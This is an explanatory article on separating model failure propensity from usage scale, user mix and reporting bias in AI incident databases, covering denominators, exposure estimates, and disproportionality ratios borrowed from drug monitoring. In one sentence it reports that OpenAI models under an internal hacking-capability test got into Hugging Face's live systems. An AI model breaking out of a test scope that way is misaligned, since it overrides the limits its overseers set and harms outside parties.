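# Telling model failures from user behaviour in AI incident data when usage is unknown

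## What an AI incident count combines

AI incident databases are public collections of cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. The entries range from chatbots that invented court rulings to robotaxis that stopped in traffic. Many name the company behind the system, so incidents can be counted by developer. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the entries of one such database, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10% of the incidents since 2015 that involve one of the ten most frequently named developers. The developer is unknown for almost half of all incidents.

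A model may appear in many of these entries for any of four reasons. It may fail more often than its rivals, or it may have more users. Its users may make riskier requests, or include more people trying to make it misbehave. Journalists and researchers may also watch it more closely than other models. OpenAI's total jumped in 2023, after the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. All four explanations fit, since the launch brought a new product, a vast audience, new kinds of requests and a lot of press coverage.

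Only the tendency to fail is a property of the model itself. It is hard to isolate because, for most kinds of AI harm, figures on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*).

### The basic terms

An *incident* is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors that the database does not independently adjudicate every claim, and that a system can be "implicated" without being the sole or main cause. Incidents include both deliberate misuse and malfunction.

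The incidents listed under any one company's name therefore differ in kind. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists criminals who used ChatGPT to write malware, a lawyer who gave a court precedents that ChatGPT had made up, and the events of July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each case adds one to the total. The malware writers were *hostile users*, people who deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output or take harmful actions. The lawyer was merely careless, and the Hugging Face case involved no outside user.

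*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for a failure to occur. A failure is a harmful output or action by the system, whether or not anyone notices it. Exposure can be very large. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) observe in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that an application with millions of monthly users will affect thousands of them even if it has only a small chance of inventing facts.

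Exposure also needs a unit, such as conversations, users or runs of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), and the choice of unit changes the rate. For a hospital, *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) considers counting model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or patient encounters in which AI is active in any capacity. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same injuries would give a much lower rate per output than per encounter. The exposure figure an analyst divides by is the *denominator*. Failures divided by exposure, with no further adjustment, give the *crude rate*.

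*Propensity* is the probability that a given model fails in a given context. A context is a combination of user, request and setting, such as a student who wants help with an essay or a fraudster who wants a script for phone calls. A model's propensity varies by context, so its overall failure rate depends on its *context mix*, the share of its use that falls in each context. Two models with the same propensity in every context will still have different crude rates if one receives a larger share of difficult requests. Hostile use attracts the most attention, and its share of all use is the *misuse base rate*.

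*Reporting probability* is the chance that a failure, once it has happened, enters the data under analysis. It depends on whether a journalist writes a story, and also on whether somebody acts on the failure, because Atherton and McGregor's guide usually treats a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on as a product error, not an incident.

The last term is the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in the same situation with a different model or a different user. For example, another chatbot might not have invented those court cases, or another lawyer might have looked them up before filing. The database's editors apply a different counterfactual test. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An event can pass that test without showing whether another model would have done better.

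### How cases reach the databases

Two collections supply much of the evidence, and both depend mainly on the news.

People do most of the work of compiling the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. Contributors submit documents, chiefly news articles but also some legal filings, academic papers and social media posts, and editors decide whether each one describes a new event or belongs to an existing entry. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors find cases passively, by reading an article about an incident and then sending it in. According to the database's own description, its contents are representative of "public incidents" and not of every incident known in the industry.

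The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to sort news coverage for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news intelligence service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles in the same way, and the most common article label overrides the event's label. To catch duplicates, another model compares each new case with the most similar existing ones. The system gathers articles for four days after an event. Later coverage, such as reports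 of a lawsuit two months afterwards, is likely to be counted as a separate event.

These methods produce very different totals. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from these two collections and a third, AIAAIC, for 2016 to September 2026, leaving 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor. The companies that provided or deployed the systems had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the study's main sample.

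A single database entry can cover one failure or many. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two matching entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated represented about 10,000 to 110,000 harmful conversations, because a couple of the entries summarised whole patterns of use. The database's editors had already proposed a separate category, the "variant", for cases in which the same system does similar harm for the same reasons (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). An index can also combine different kinds of event. The one in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds together harms that occurred, misuse that companies blocked, and lawsuits.

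A failure has to pass through a series of filters before it is counted. Mengesha and colleagues name six: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must exist, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. Because the chances multiply, only one failure in 64 would enter the data if each filter let through half of what reached it. News coverage also favours some kinds of harm over others, so the share of failures that gets through differs between models.

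An incident count can rise because an editor searched for more incidents, without the AI systems involved becoming more dangerous. The *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (Atherton, 2026), which covers 109 new entries, describes concentrated searches of news sources in the Balkans and southeastern Europe. Among other things, these searches found Croatian deepfake advertisements from 2023 and 2024.

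### The four factors

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and Mengesha and colleagues both break a raw incident count into three parts: the scale of use, the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, and the likelihood that a harm comes to light. The frequency of harm still mixes the model with its users, because harm per conversation depends on what the conversations are about. Separating those two gives four factors. For a model m:

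Expected reports for m = N_m × Σ_x q_m(x) p_m(x) s_m(x)

Here a report is a failure that reaches the data, counted once however many articles describe it. N_m is exposure, such as the number of conversations in a year. The letter x stands for a context, and q_m(x) is the share of the model's use in that context, so the shares add up to one. The model's propensity to fail there is p_m(x), and s_m(x) is the probability that a failure in that context gets reported. Multiplying N_m by q_m(x) gives the number of conversations in a context, multiplying by p_m(x) gives the failures among them, and multiplying by s_m(x) gives the failures that get reported. The sign Σ means adding up the results for all contexts. "Expected" means the average over chance variation, so an actual count may be higher or lower.

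An analyst who has only incident reports knows the left-hand side roughly and wants to find p. Even with only two contexts, ordinary and hostile, the right-hand side has six unknowns: the amount of use, the hostile share (the ordinary share follows from it), two propensities and two reporting probabilities. A single count cannot determine all six, and sorting the reports by context gives only two counts, which is still too few.

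Companies have usage figures, which would remove N and q from the list of unknowns. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect comprehensive incident data on their own systems, but that outsiders cannot analyse data that stays inside the company. Yet even full disclosure of N and q would leave p and s multiplied together in each context. If every propensity doubled and every reporting probability halved, the expected number of reports would not change. Collecting more reports would reduce the scatter due to chance and so give a more precise estimate of the product of p and s, but it would not show the value of either one separately.

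Comparing two models may help isolate propensity, because factors they share cancel. If A and B had the same amount of use, the same mix of contexts and the same reporting probabilities, any difference in their expected reports would have to come from propensity. Every attempt to learn about a model from reports assumes that some factors cancel in this way, and much of the disagreement among analysts is about which ones do.

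There is some evidence that the probability of an incident being reported varies too much over time to cancel out. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report every collision within ten days. If the news picked up a steady fraction of those collisions, the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database should rise and fall with the official count. Abraham and colleagues compared the two series from 2019 to early 2025 and found a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relation. But the database never had more than four such incidents in a month, and with numbers that small, chance would weaken the correlation even if the fraction were steady.

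Shares have the same problem as totals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents. In the 336 records where a generative system itself took the action, 24% involved harm to a real party, and the rest were mostly demonstrations by researchers. Leaving out the ten most prolific sources raised the figure to 40%, without any change in the agents. Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from the registry because it has neither denominators nor comparison systems.

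### Two models with the same propensity

The simple comparisons can be badly wrong, as an invented example shows. Models A and B are equally safe. Each fails once in a million ordinary conversations and once in a thousand hostile ones. They differ in how many people use them, who those people are, and how much attention their failures get.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 10 million |
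| Hostile share | 0.1% | 1% |
| Hostile conversations | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures in ordinary conversations | about 100 | about 10 |
| Failures in hostile conversations | 100 | 100 |
| All failures | about 200 | about 110 |
| Share of failures reported | 5% | 2% |
| Expected reports | about 10 | about 2 |
| Failures per million conversations | about 2 | about 11 |

An analyst who counts reports compares 10 for A with 2.2 for B (the unrounded figure) and finds A about 4.5 times worse. Another analyst, with data on every failure and every conversation, which no outsider has, calculates the crude rates and finds B 5.5 times worse. Both conclusions are wrong, because the two models have the same propensity in each context. If B had A's users, its crude rate would drop from 11 per million to 2 without any change to the model.

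The factor of 4.5 comes from three differences unrelated to propensity. A has 10 times the use, its gentler mix of contexts divides its reports by 5.5, and its failures are 2.5 times as likely to come to light. Correcting for only one of these can make the comparison worse. The obvious step once a company publishes its usage is to divide reports by conversations. This gives 0.1 reports per million for A and 0.22 for B, which makes B look 2.2 times worse.

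The same reports could also come from models that differ in safety. If both of A's propensities were halved and its reporting probability rose from 5% to 10%, A would be twice as safe as B in every context, but the expected number of reports would still be 10 for A and 2.2 for B. Chance also matters with numbers this small. If failures occur independently, B will have no reports about one time in nine, and someone may mistake that for a clean record.

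### The main views

Santoro holds that a count of harms can't be interpreted without a denominator, so usage figures must come before any judgement about the model. Others think reports alone can reveal a faulty model if one kind of failure makes up a much larger share of its reports than of reports about comparable systems. Another approach compares different models used by the same people, to remove the effect of differences between users. Some analysts would rather test every model on the same user inputs and compare *standardised rates*, the failure rates the models would have on one fixed mix of contexts. Others doubt that the model's part in a failure can be separated from the user's in many cases, because the failure develops over a long exchange to which both contributed.

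## The view that counts without usage figures say nothing about the model

If reports of AI harm double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or people may have become better at noticing and reporting failures. Santoro argues that nobody can tell these explanations apart without usage figures, and that a count of harms therefore cannot be interpreted on its own.

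Crash counts for self-driving cars can be misleading without mileage. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell by about 40%, from 9.4 to 5.4, even though the number of reports almost doubled. Someone with only the counts would wrongly conclude that the cars had become almost twice as dangerous.

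Santoro calls autonomous vehicles the one AI field where the denominator problem largely does not exist. Even there, Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the mileage. For 2025 they started from public milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled them up to the whole industry. To do this they averaged two figures for Waymo's share, 49% of the miles and 68% of the crash reports. But Waymo's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if it crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which is one of the things a crash rate is meant to measure. The conclusion holds anyway, because using either share alone would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, and both are below 9.4.

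### Choosing the unit

Most AI systems have no usage measure comparable to a car's mileage. For deepfakes, Santoro considers counting the synthetic files people generate, the people who see them, or the situations in which a fake could do harm, but no registry records any of these. Hiring has plenty of usage figures, such as the estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. But the relevant number is how many individual hiring decisions AI influences, which nobody knows because employers do not have to disclose them.

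Medicine is Santoro's hardest case, although hospitals already track adverse events and so have the numerator for a rate. In an invented example, ten patients in a hospital suffer injuries in which AI may have played a part. If AI was active in 10,000 patient encounters, the rate is one injury per 1,000 encounters. If those encounters included 40,000 decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation, the rate is one per 4,000 decisions. If the software produced two million outputs, most of which no clinician ever saw, the rate is one per 200,000 outputs. All three rates are correct, but they can't be compared, and some are easy to improve without helping anybody. A hospital that switched to software producing twice as many outputs would halve its injury rate per output even if just as many patients were hurt.

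The units also differ in how easily a hospital could measure them. Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing records, but an encounter where AI played a trivial part counts the same as one where it drove the diagnosis. Counting outputs captures all of the software's activity, but current hospital systems can't trace which output contributed to which injury. Assisted decisions fall between the two, and most electronic health records don't flag them today, though better logging could. Santoro adds that the choice of unit implies a view about responsibility. For example, a rate per assisted decision depends on what clinicians do with the software's advice as well as on the advice itself.

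The same difficulty affects chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The percentages differ partly because the definitions differ, but they would differ even under one definition, because someone who sends hundreds of messages in a week counts once among users and hundreds of times among messages.

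### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues try to make the denominator view workable where nobody publishes the usage figures it needs. They have the analyst begin with a *monitoring question* that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For the cars, these are autonomous vehicles, miles driven on US public roads, incidents involving injury or property damage, and a calendar year. This settles the unit of exposure before any counting starts.

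The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two consecutive periods. The analyst trusts direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as the crash filings, most. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, for example by multiplying a census figure by the share of survey respondents who say they have encountered a certain scam. If that is impossible too, experts suggest a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. News-based incident databases mostly give a lower bound on harm, since the true total can't be smaller than what they have recorded.

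Comparing the growth of harm with the growth of exposure shows whether harm per unit of exposure has gone up or down. The result falls into one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per unit of exposure rises | Harm per unit of exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

A harm labelled "mitigating" can still be growing in total, as the car crashes were, so Mengesha and colleagues want readers to see the underlying estimates next to the label.

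They also argue that trends are more trustworthy than levels, because a constant bias cancels out when we compare one period with another. If news databases caught 1% of failures in each of two years, the growth in reports would match the growth in failures. This works only if the bias is stable, and the poor match between news reports and official collision counts in California gives some reason to doubt that it is.

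The procedure often ends without an answer. In one case, Mengesha and colleagues ask how many large financial firms suffer data breaches from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The telecoms company Verizon collects breach data from many contributors. Its count for large financial firms fell from 117 breaches to 50 in a year, while its count for financial firms of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300. The drop probably reflects changes in who contributed data. There is also no usable denominator, because no source counts attempted attacks, so the case can't be classified. A case on wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors ends the same way, because nobody systematically records how many searches state and local police run. Rates of deliberate harm are especially hard to calculate, because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failed ones go unreported.

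### The self-harm case

The paper's main example is the number of conversations in which American users turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. A naive reader who looked only at the sixfold rise in matching entries in the AI Incident Database would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues began with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They took the roughly 18% who live in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic to scale the figure up to cover other companies' products. That gave about 34 million American users a week at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. They then assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week,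 which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. The result counts a person once for each week in which they had at least one such conversation, however many they had that week.

They used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response. The share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They multiplied the number of conversations each month by that month's share to estimate how many were harmful.

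| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Harmful conversations | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, so the paper classifies the case as Mitigating. It gives the change in harm per conversation as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the fraction is inverted. The correct calculation is 1.7/3, or about 0.57 (0.56 from the figures in the table), so the error does not affect the conclusion.

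The paper gives Mitigating a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. These weights come from a simulation based on guessed error ranges, so 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. The analyst first guesses how far off each estimate might be, in this case a factor of 2 either way for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A computer then draws many random values within roughly those limits and records which trajectory each draw produces. With these inputs, about 82% of draws come out as Mitigating. Because a minority of draws point the other way, the method then shifts some of the weight to Unclassifiable, which lowers the Mitigating figure to 58.6%.

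The simulation is also too pessimistic in one respect. It draws harm and exposure independently, but in this case Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of conversations by 50%, they also overestimated the number of harmful ones by 50%, and the error cancels in the ratio. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the uncertainty about exposure, accounting for this would raise the weight for Mitigating to about 80%.

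But these weights reflect only the guessed margins of error, and the source of the fall from 60% to 33% matters more. Because harm is calculated as exposure multiplied by a failure share, dividing harm by exposure returns the failure share, and the 0.15% cancels out. User numbers affect the result only by giving some months more weight than others, so the improved models of late 2025, when chatbots had the most users, count for more. The drop in harm per conversation therefore restates OpenAI's test results for its own models, and the estimate of exposure contributed almost nothing to the finding about safety.

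The calculation also doesn't account for changes in what users do. Mengesha and colleagues applied one percentage, published in October 2025, to every week of both years and to every company's chatbot. If people in crisis became twice as likely to confide in a chatbot during 2025, the estimate would not reflect it. It also would not reflect a shift towards longer or more difficult conversations, in which models may fail more often. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods mature and its users' behaviour changes.

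There is good evidence that ChatGPT's users and their requests changed. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks what people with individual accounts ask for, using a sample of messages that begins in July 2024. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that writing fell from 34.1% of messages that month to 25.7% in June 2025 and 21.4% in September 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth beyond the early adopters, across age groups and in more countries. None of these figures concerns suicidal users in particular, but given these changes, it would be surprising if their share had stayed at exactly 0.15%.

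The estimated levels of harm are even less reliable than the trend. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Applying them to every conversation with a suicidal user probably overstates the harm, perhaps by a lot. The definitions also do not quite match. A reply that leaves out a crisis helpline, for example, might fall short of OpenAI's standard without encouraging self-harm.

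The direction of the trend is more certain. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards and model update of autumn 2025 cut the rate of non-compliant responses about self-harm by 65%, and it reports significant improvements in real traffic as well as in tests. Clinicians who compared models on difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says that in later tests, which simulated long conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed safety policy in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Other companies' chatbots may have improved less, but even if all of them had stayed at a 60% failure share, the combined share for 2025 would have been about 44%.

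ChatGPT probably did become safer in these conversations, but the evidence for this comes from grading responses and would be just as strong if nobody had estimated how many conversations took place. The exposure figures help explain how the total number of harmful conversations could rise while the models improved.

### When a proxy stands in for usage

Other analysts have built denominators from weaker data. Abraham and colleagues borrow from public health, where officials often judge the stage of an epidemic from incomplete case counts. They define six phases for a type of AI incident, running from no evidenced occurrence through rapid expansion and two endemic phases (in which incidents stay at a steady level) to rare and mitigated. They correct incident counts for reporting delays, then adjust them for exposure and, for deepfakes, media attention. They assign a phase based on how high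 the adjusted figure is and whether it is rising.

For self-driving cars, they use the mileage that companies report to the state of California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of news-reported incidents stayed roughly flat while mileage grew, so the rate per mile fell. The decline was not statistically significant, because with so few incidents, chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong about 27% of the time.

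Accurate usage figures can't correct for incomplete incident counts, either. The phases that Abraham and colleagues assigned from news-reported incidents matched those they assigned from mandatory collision reports in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Dividing both series by the same mileage would not make the news reports more complete. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a statistical model can't determine the phase from news data alone, and that experts who know the industry should decide, using the model as an aid.

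Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so the researchers built a proxy for exposure from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can "star" projects they like. They added up the stars of eight major deepfake projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months as the tools age. After adjusting for this proxy and for Google searches, they found that deepfake incidents moved to a persistently higher level in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged. The shift still appears when they vary the half-life and other settings, but its date is less certain. With a more sensitive setting for detecting breaks in the series, the higher level begins only in January 2023, the year the raw count surged.

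It is much less clear that stars measure exposure, because they record programmers' interest in free tools. A fraudster who uses a commercial app adds no stars, and one popular tool could produce ten fakes or ten million. The proxy matters most at the end of the series. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because stars had grown so quickly. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or stars had merely grown faster than incidents. The label for the years since 2022 is also a matter of judgement. Under their six-phase rules it is "endemic mitigated", but they prefer "endemic unmitigated" because nobody has shown that any intervention reduced the risk.

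*Underwriting the Agent Economy* applies the same idea to frontier AI as a whole. Its authors wanted something like deaths per vehicle mile, and since no single source could provide it, they built two indices that both start at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI
- OpenAI's figures for complaints, content moderation and reports of child abuse material
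- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits over generative AI

The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users and daily messages, the tokens (pieces of text) that models process, and business spending on access to models. Spending gets double weight to balance the consumer figures.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents relative to usage had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. To check that no single source drove the result, the ratio was recalculated with each series left out in turn. It still fell, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. It also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two series. The exception kept only the two companies' own disclosures, which lack most of the data for 2023.

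These checks show that the result does not depend on one odd series, but they can't detect a weakness that all the series share. The ratio of reports to usage depends on how likely a failure is to be reported as well as on how often systems fail. If the chance of a failure becoming public had dropped by 80% as AI became routine, the ratio would have dropped by 80% with no improvement in the technology. The authors suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of increased media attention in the AI Incident Database. If they are right, part of the decline in their index comes from failures going unreported.

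They argue that other biases make their conclusion more cautious. For instance, company figures include misuse that the company blocked, which inflates the incident index. But both indices start at 1 in 2023, so this would make the conclusion more cautious only if the inflation had grown over time; a constant exaggeration would not affect the trend. Some of the lawsuits also have little to do with failures in use. The search terms include well-known training datasets, and the list contains a copyright suit by Toronto Star Newspapers against OpenAI. More conversations with ChatGPT would not lead to more disputes over its training data.

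A comparison within one company shows a much smaller change. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by 5.8, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Even this small change is hard to interpret, because a company that invests in detection will find more violations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes its overall result as directional, not definitive, and notes that three yearly data points cannot establish a trend. The overall result is reasonable evidence that public signs of trouble have grown more slowly than use, but weak evidence that models have become safer.

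### What a crude rate still mixes together

Santoro is right that a count can't show whether a model fails more often than its rivals or than it did a year ago. But "uninterpretable" is a little too strong, because a count sets a minimum for total harm, and a single well-documented case proves that a failure can happen.

Dividing by exposure removes the effect of scale, which is often the largest distortion when use grows severalfold in two years. It does not correct for failures that go unrecorded. Even if every failure were recorded, the crude rate would still depend on who uses the model and for what, which is why the equally safe models A and B had such different rates. Changes in use can also hide an improvement in a single model. Suppose that the share of users who talk to a chatbot about suicide rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, while the share of those users who get a harmful response falls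 from 60% to 40%. The model has improved, but the harm rate per user is 0.06% in both periods.

Mengesha and colleagues use a narrower denominator, counting only conversations with users at risk. This avoids the problem in this example, because a rise in the number of such users no longer affects the rate. But differences remain within this group. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are also drawn to companion chatbots designed to agree with them, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for companion chatbots. Santoro wants hospitals to break their rates down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since a respectable average can hide poor results for one group. Each split requires harm and exposure figures for the same groups, but most public sources don't provide even the totals.

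Santoro also accepts that a hospital with perfect records of AI-assisted decisions could not tell from its injury rate whether the AI caused the injuries. If doctors consult the software mainly about their sickest patients, assisted decisions will have worse outcomes however good the advice is. To find out what the AI contributed, the hospital would need to compare those patients with similar ones whose doctors decided without it.

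## The view that reports alone can reveal a faulty model

Drug regulators look for dangerous side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. They compare the kinds of harm reported for one drug with the kinds reported for others. If the same method worked for AI, outsiders could spot a faulty model without waiting for companies to publish usage figures.

*SurVigilance* (Mukhopadhyay and Markatou, 2025) describes the data behind these methods. Clinical trials give the best evidence about a drug before approval, but their results do not always generalise, so regulators continue to monitor the drug once it is on sale. Health workers, patients and carers report suspected harm from medicines. The largest collection of these reports, the World Health Organization's VigiBase, has received more than 30 million since 1968.

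Reports of drug side effects have many of the same weaknesses as AI incident data. Many side effects go unreported, some reports blame the wrong drug, and a news story can prompt a surge of reports about one product. Regulators therefore treat an unusual pattern as a *signal*, meaning a reason to investigate, and look for confirmation in other sources, such as medical records.

The search for such patterns is called *disproportionality analysis*. According to *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024), it is the dominant statistical approach in the literature on monitoring drug reports.

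### The two-by-two table

To apply the method to AI, an analyst puts a model in place of the drug and a type of harm in place of the side effect. Suppose a database holds 2,200 reports about chatbots, 400 of them about one model:

| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under study | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All other models | 60 | 1,740 | 1,800 |

The *proportional reporting ratio*, which Evans, Waller and Davis described in 2001, divides a problem's share of the reports about one product by its share of the reports about others. Self-harm makes up 10% of the reports about this model and 3.3% of the reports about the others, so the ratio is 3.0.

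The *reporting odds ratio* compares the odds that a report is about self-harm. This model has 9 other reports for every self-harm report and the other models have 29, so the ratio is 29 divided by 9, or about 3.2. The two measures are close when the harm makes up a small share of all reports and differ more when it is common.

An excess this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.0 to 4.4 for the proportional reporting ratio and about 2.1 to 4.9 for the reporting odds ratio. However, these intervals are calculated as if the reports were independent, so they are too narrow if one news story prompts ten people to report similar cases.

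### Small counts

Ratios become erratic when there are few reports. To see this, it helps to calculate how many reports an analyst would expect if the model had the same pattern as the database as a whole. In the example, self-harm accounts for 100 of 2,200 reports, so 400 reports about a typical model would include about 18. The observed 40 is 2.2 times as many. (This is lower than 3.0 because the benchmark now includes the model's own reports.)

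A new model may have so few reports that the expected number for a very rare harm is 0.1. A single report of that harm then gives a ratio of 10, which would put this model far above the first one.

Bayesian methods deal with this by assuming at the start that the true ratio is probably near 1, then adjusting that estimate to fit the data. In one simple version, the analyst adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. The ratio for the new model then falls from 10 to 1.5/0.6 = 2.5, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 7.8, so the true ratio might well be below 1. The ratio for the first model only falls from 2.20 to 2.17. Statisticians call this pull towards 1 *shrinkage*. Bate and colleagues introduced a Bayesian method for drug reports in 1998. A later method, the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, uses the spread of ratios across the whole database to calculate how much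 to shrink each one.

Shrinkage is useful because analysts usually screen many combinations at once. Fifty models and twenty types of harm make 1,000 pairs. If each pair has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 25 will look suspicious even if nothing is wrong. But shrinkage also makes a real but rare fault take longer to show up.

### What cancels and what remains

The case for using reports alone depends on which of the unknown factors drop out of the ratio. Call the model under study A and treat the others together as B. For each of them, let f be the rate of self-harm failures per conversation and g the rate of all other failures. Let s be the probability that a self-harm failure gets reported and t the probability for other failures. The expected number of self-harm reports about A is then its total use times f_A times s_A. Working out all four cells of the table in this way gives:

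Reporting odds ratio = [(f_A / g_A) / (f_B / g_B)] × [(s_A / t_A) / (s_B / t_B)]

Total use does not appear in the formula because a model with ten times the users has ten times as many reports of both kinds. The second bracket equals 1 if, for each model, both kinds of failure are equally likely to be reported. A's failures could then be ten times as likely to be reported as B's, perhaps because journalists watch A closely, without changing the ratio. This removes two of the factors that made the simple comparisons of incident counts misleading.

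The formula is also unaffected if people report self-harm more readily than other failures, provided that they do so to the same degree for every model. The proportional reporting ratio does shift a little in that case. The table below applies several changes to the worked example:

| Change | Proportional reporting ratio | Reporting odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| The model gets ten times the use | 3.0 | 3.2 |
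| The model fails twice as often at everything | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| People report twice as many self-harm failures, for every model | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| The model fails twice as often in self-harm conversations | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Twice as many of its conversations are with people in crisis | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| People report twice as many self-harm failures, for this model only | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| The model halves all its other failures | 5.5 | 6.4 |

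The last four changes all produce the same ratio, but only one makes the model more dangerous to someone in crisis. A companion chatbot that attracts lonely teenagers may have a high ratio even if it responds to them as well as any rival would. A widely reported lawsuit over a suicide can also raise the ratio, because families who would have kept quiet now recognise what happened and come forward. For reporting alone to explain the original ratio of 3.2, the likelihood of a self-harm failure being reported, relative to other failures, would have to be 3.2 times as high for this model as for the rest.

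In the last row, if a company fixed half of its model's other faults, the proportional reporting ratio for self-harm would nearly double, although nothing had changed for users at risk. If the model instead attracted 400 extra complaints about something unrelated, such as invented legal citations, the ratio would fall from 3.0 to 1.5.

Disproportionality therefore measures how bad a model is at one thing compared with everything else. A model that is worse than the others by the same factor at everything scores 1. Suppose a new model has 60 self-harm reports among 1,800, the same as the other models combined, but only a tenth of their use. If failures are reported at the same rate for all the models, the new model fails ten times as often per use, both on self-harm and on everything else, yet both ratios are still 1. The method would also miss a fault that all chatbots shared.

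The invented models A and B from the comparison of incident counts, which were equally safe in every context, give another warning. If an analyst sorts their reports into hostile and ordinary use, the differences in total use and press attention cancel, as they should. But B has ten times A's share of hostile conversations, so the reporting odds ratio for failures in hostile use is about 10. (The proportional reporting ratio is only 1.8, since hostile failures make up half of A's reports and can't be more than twice as large a share of B's.)

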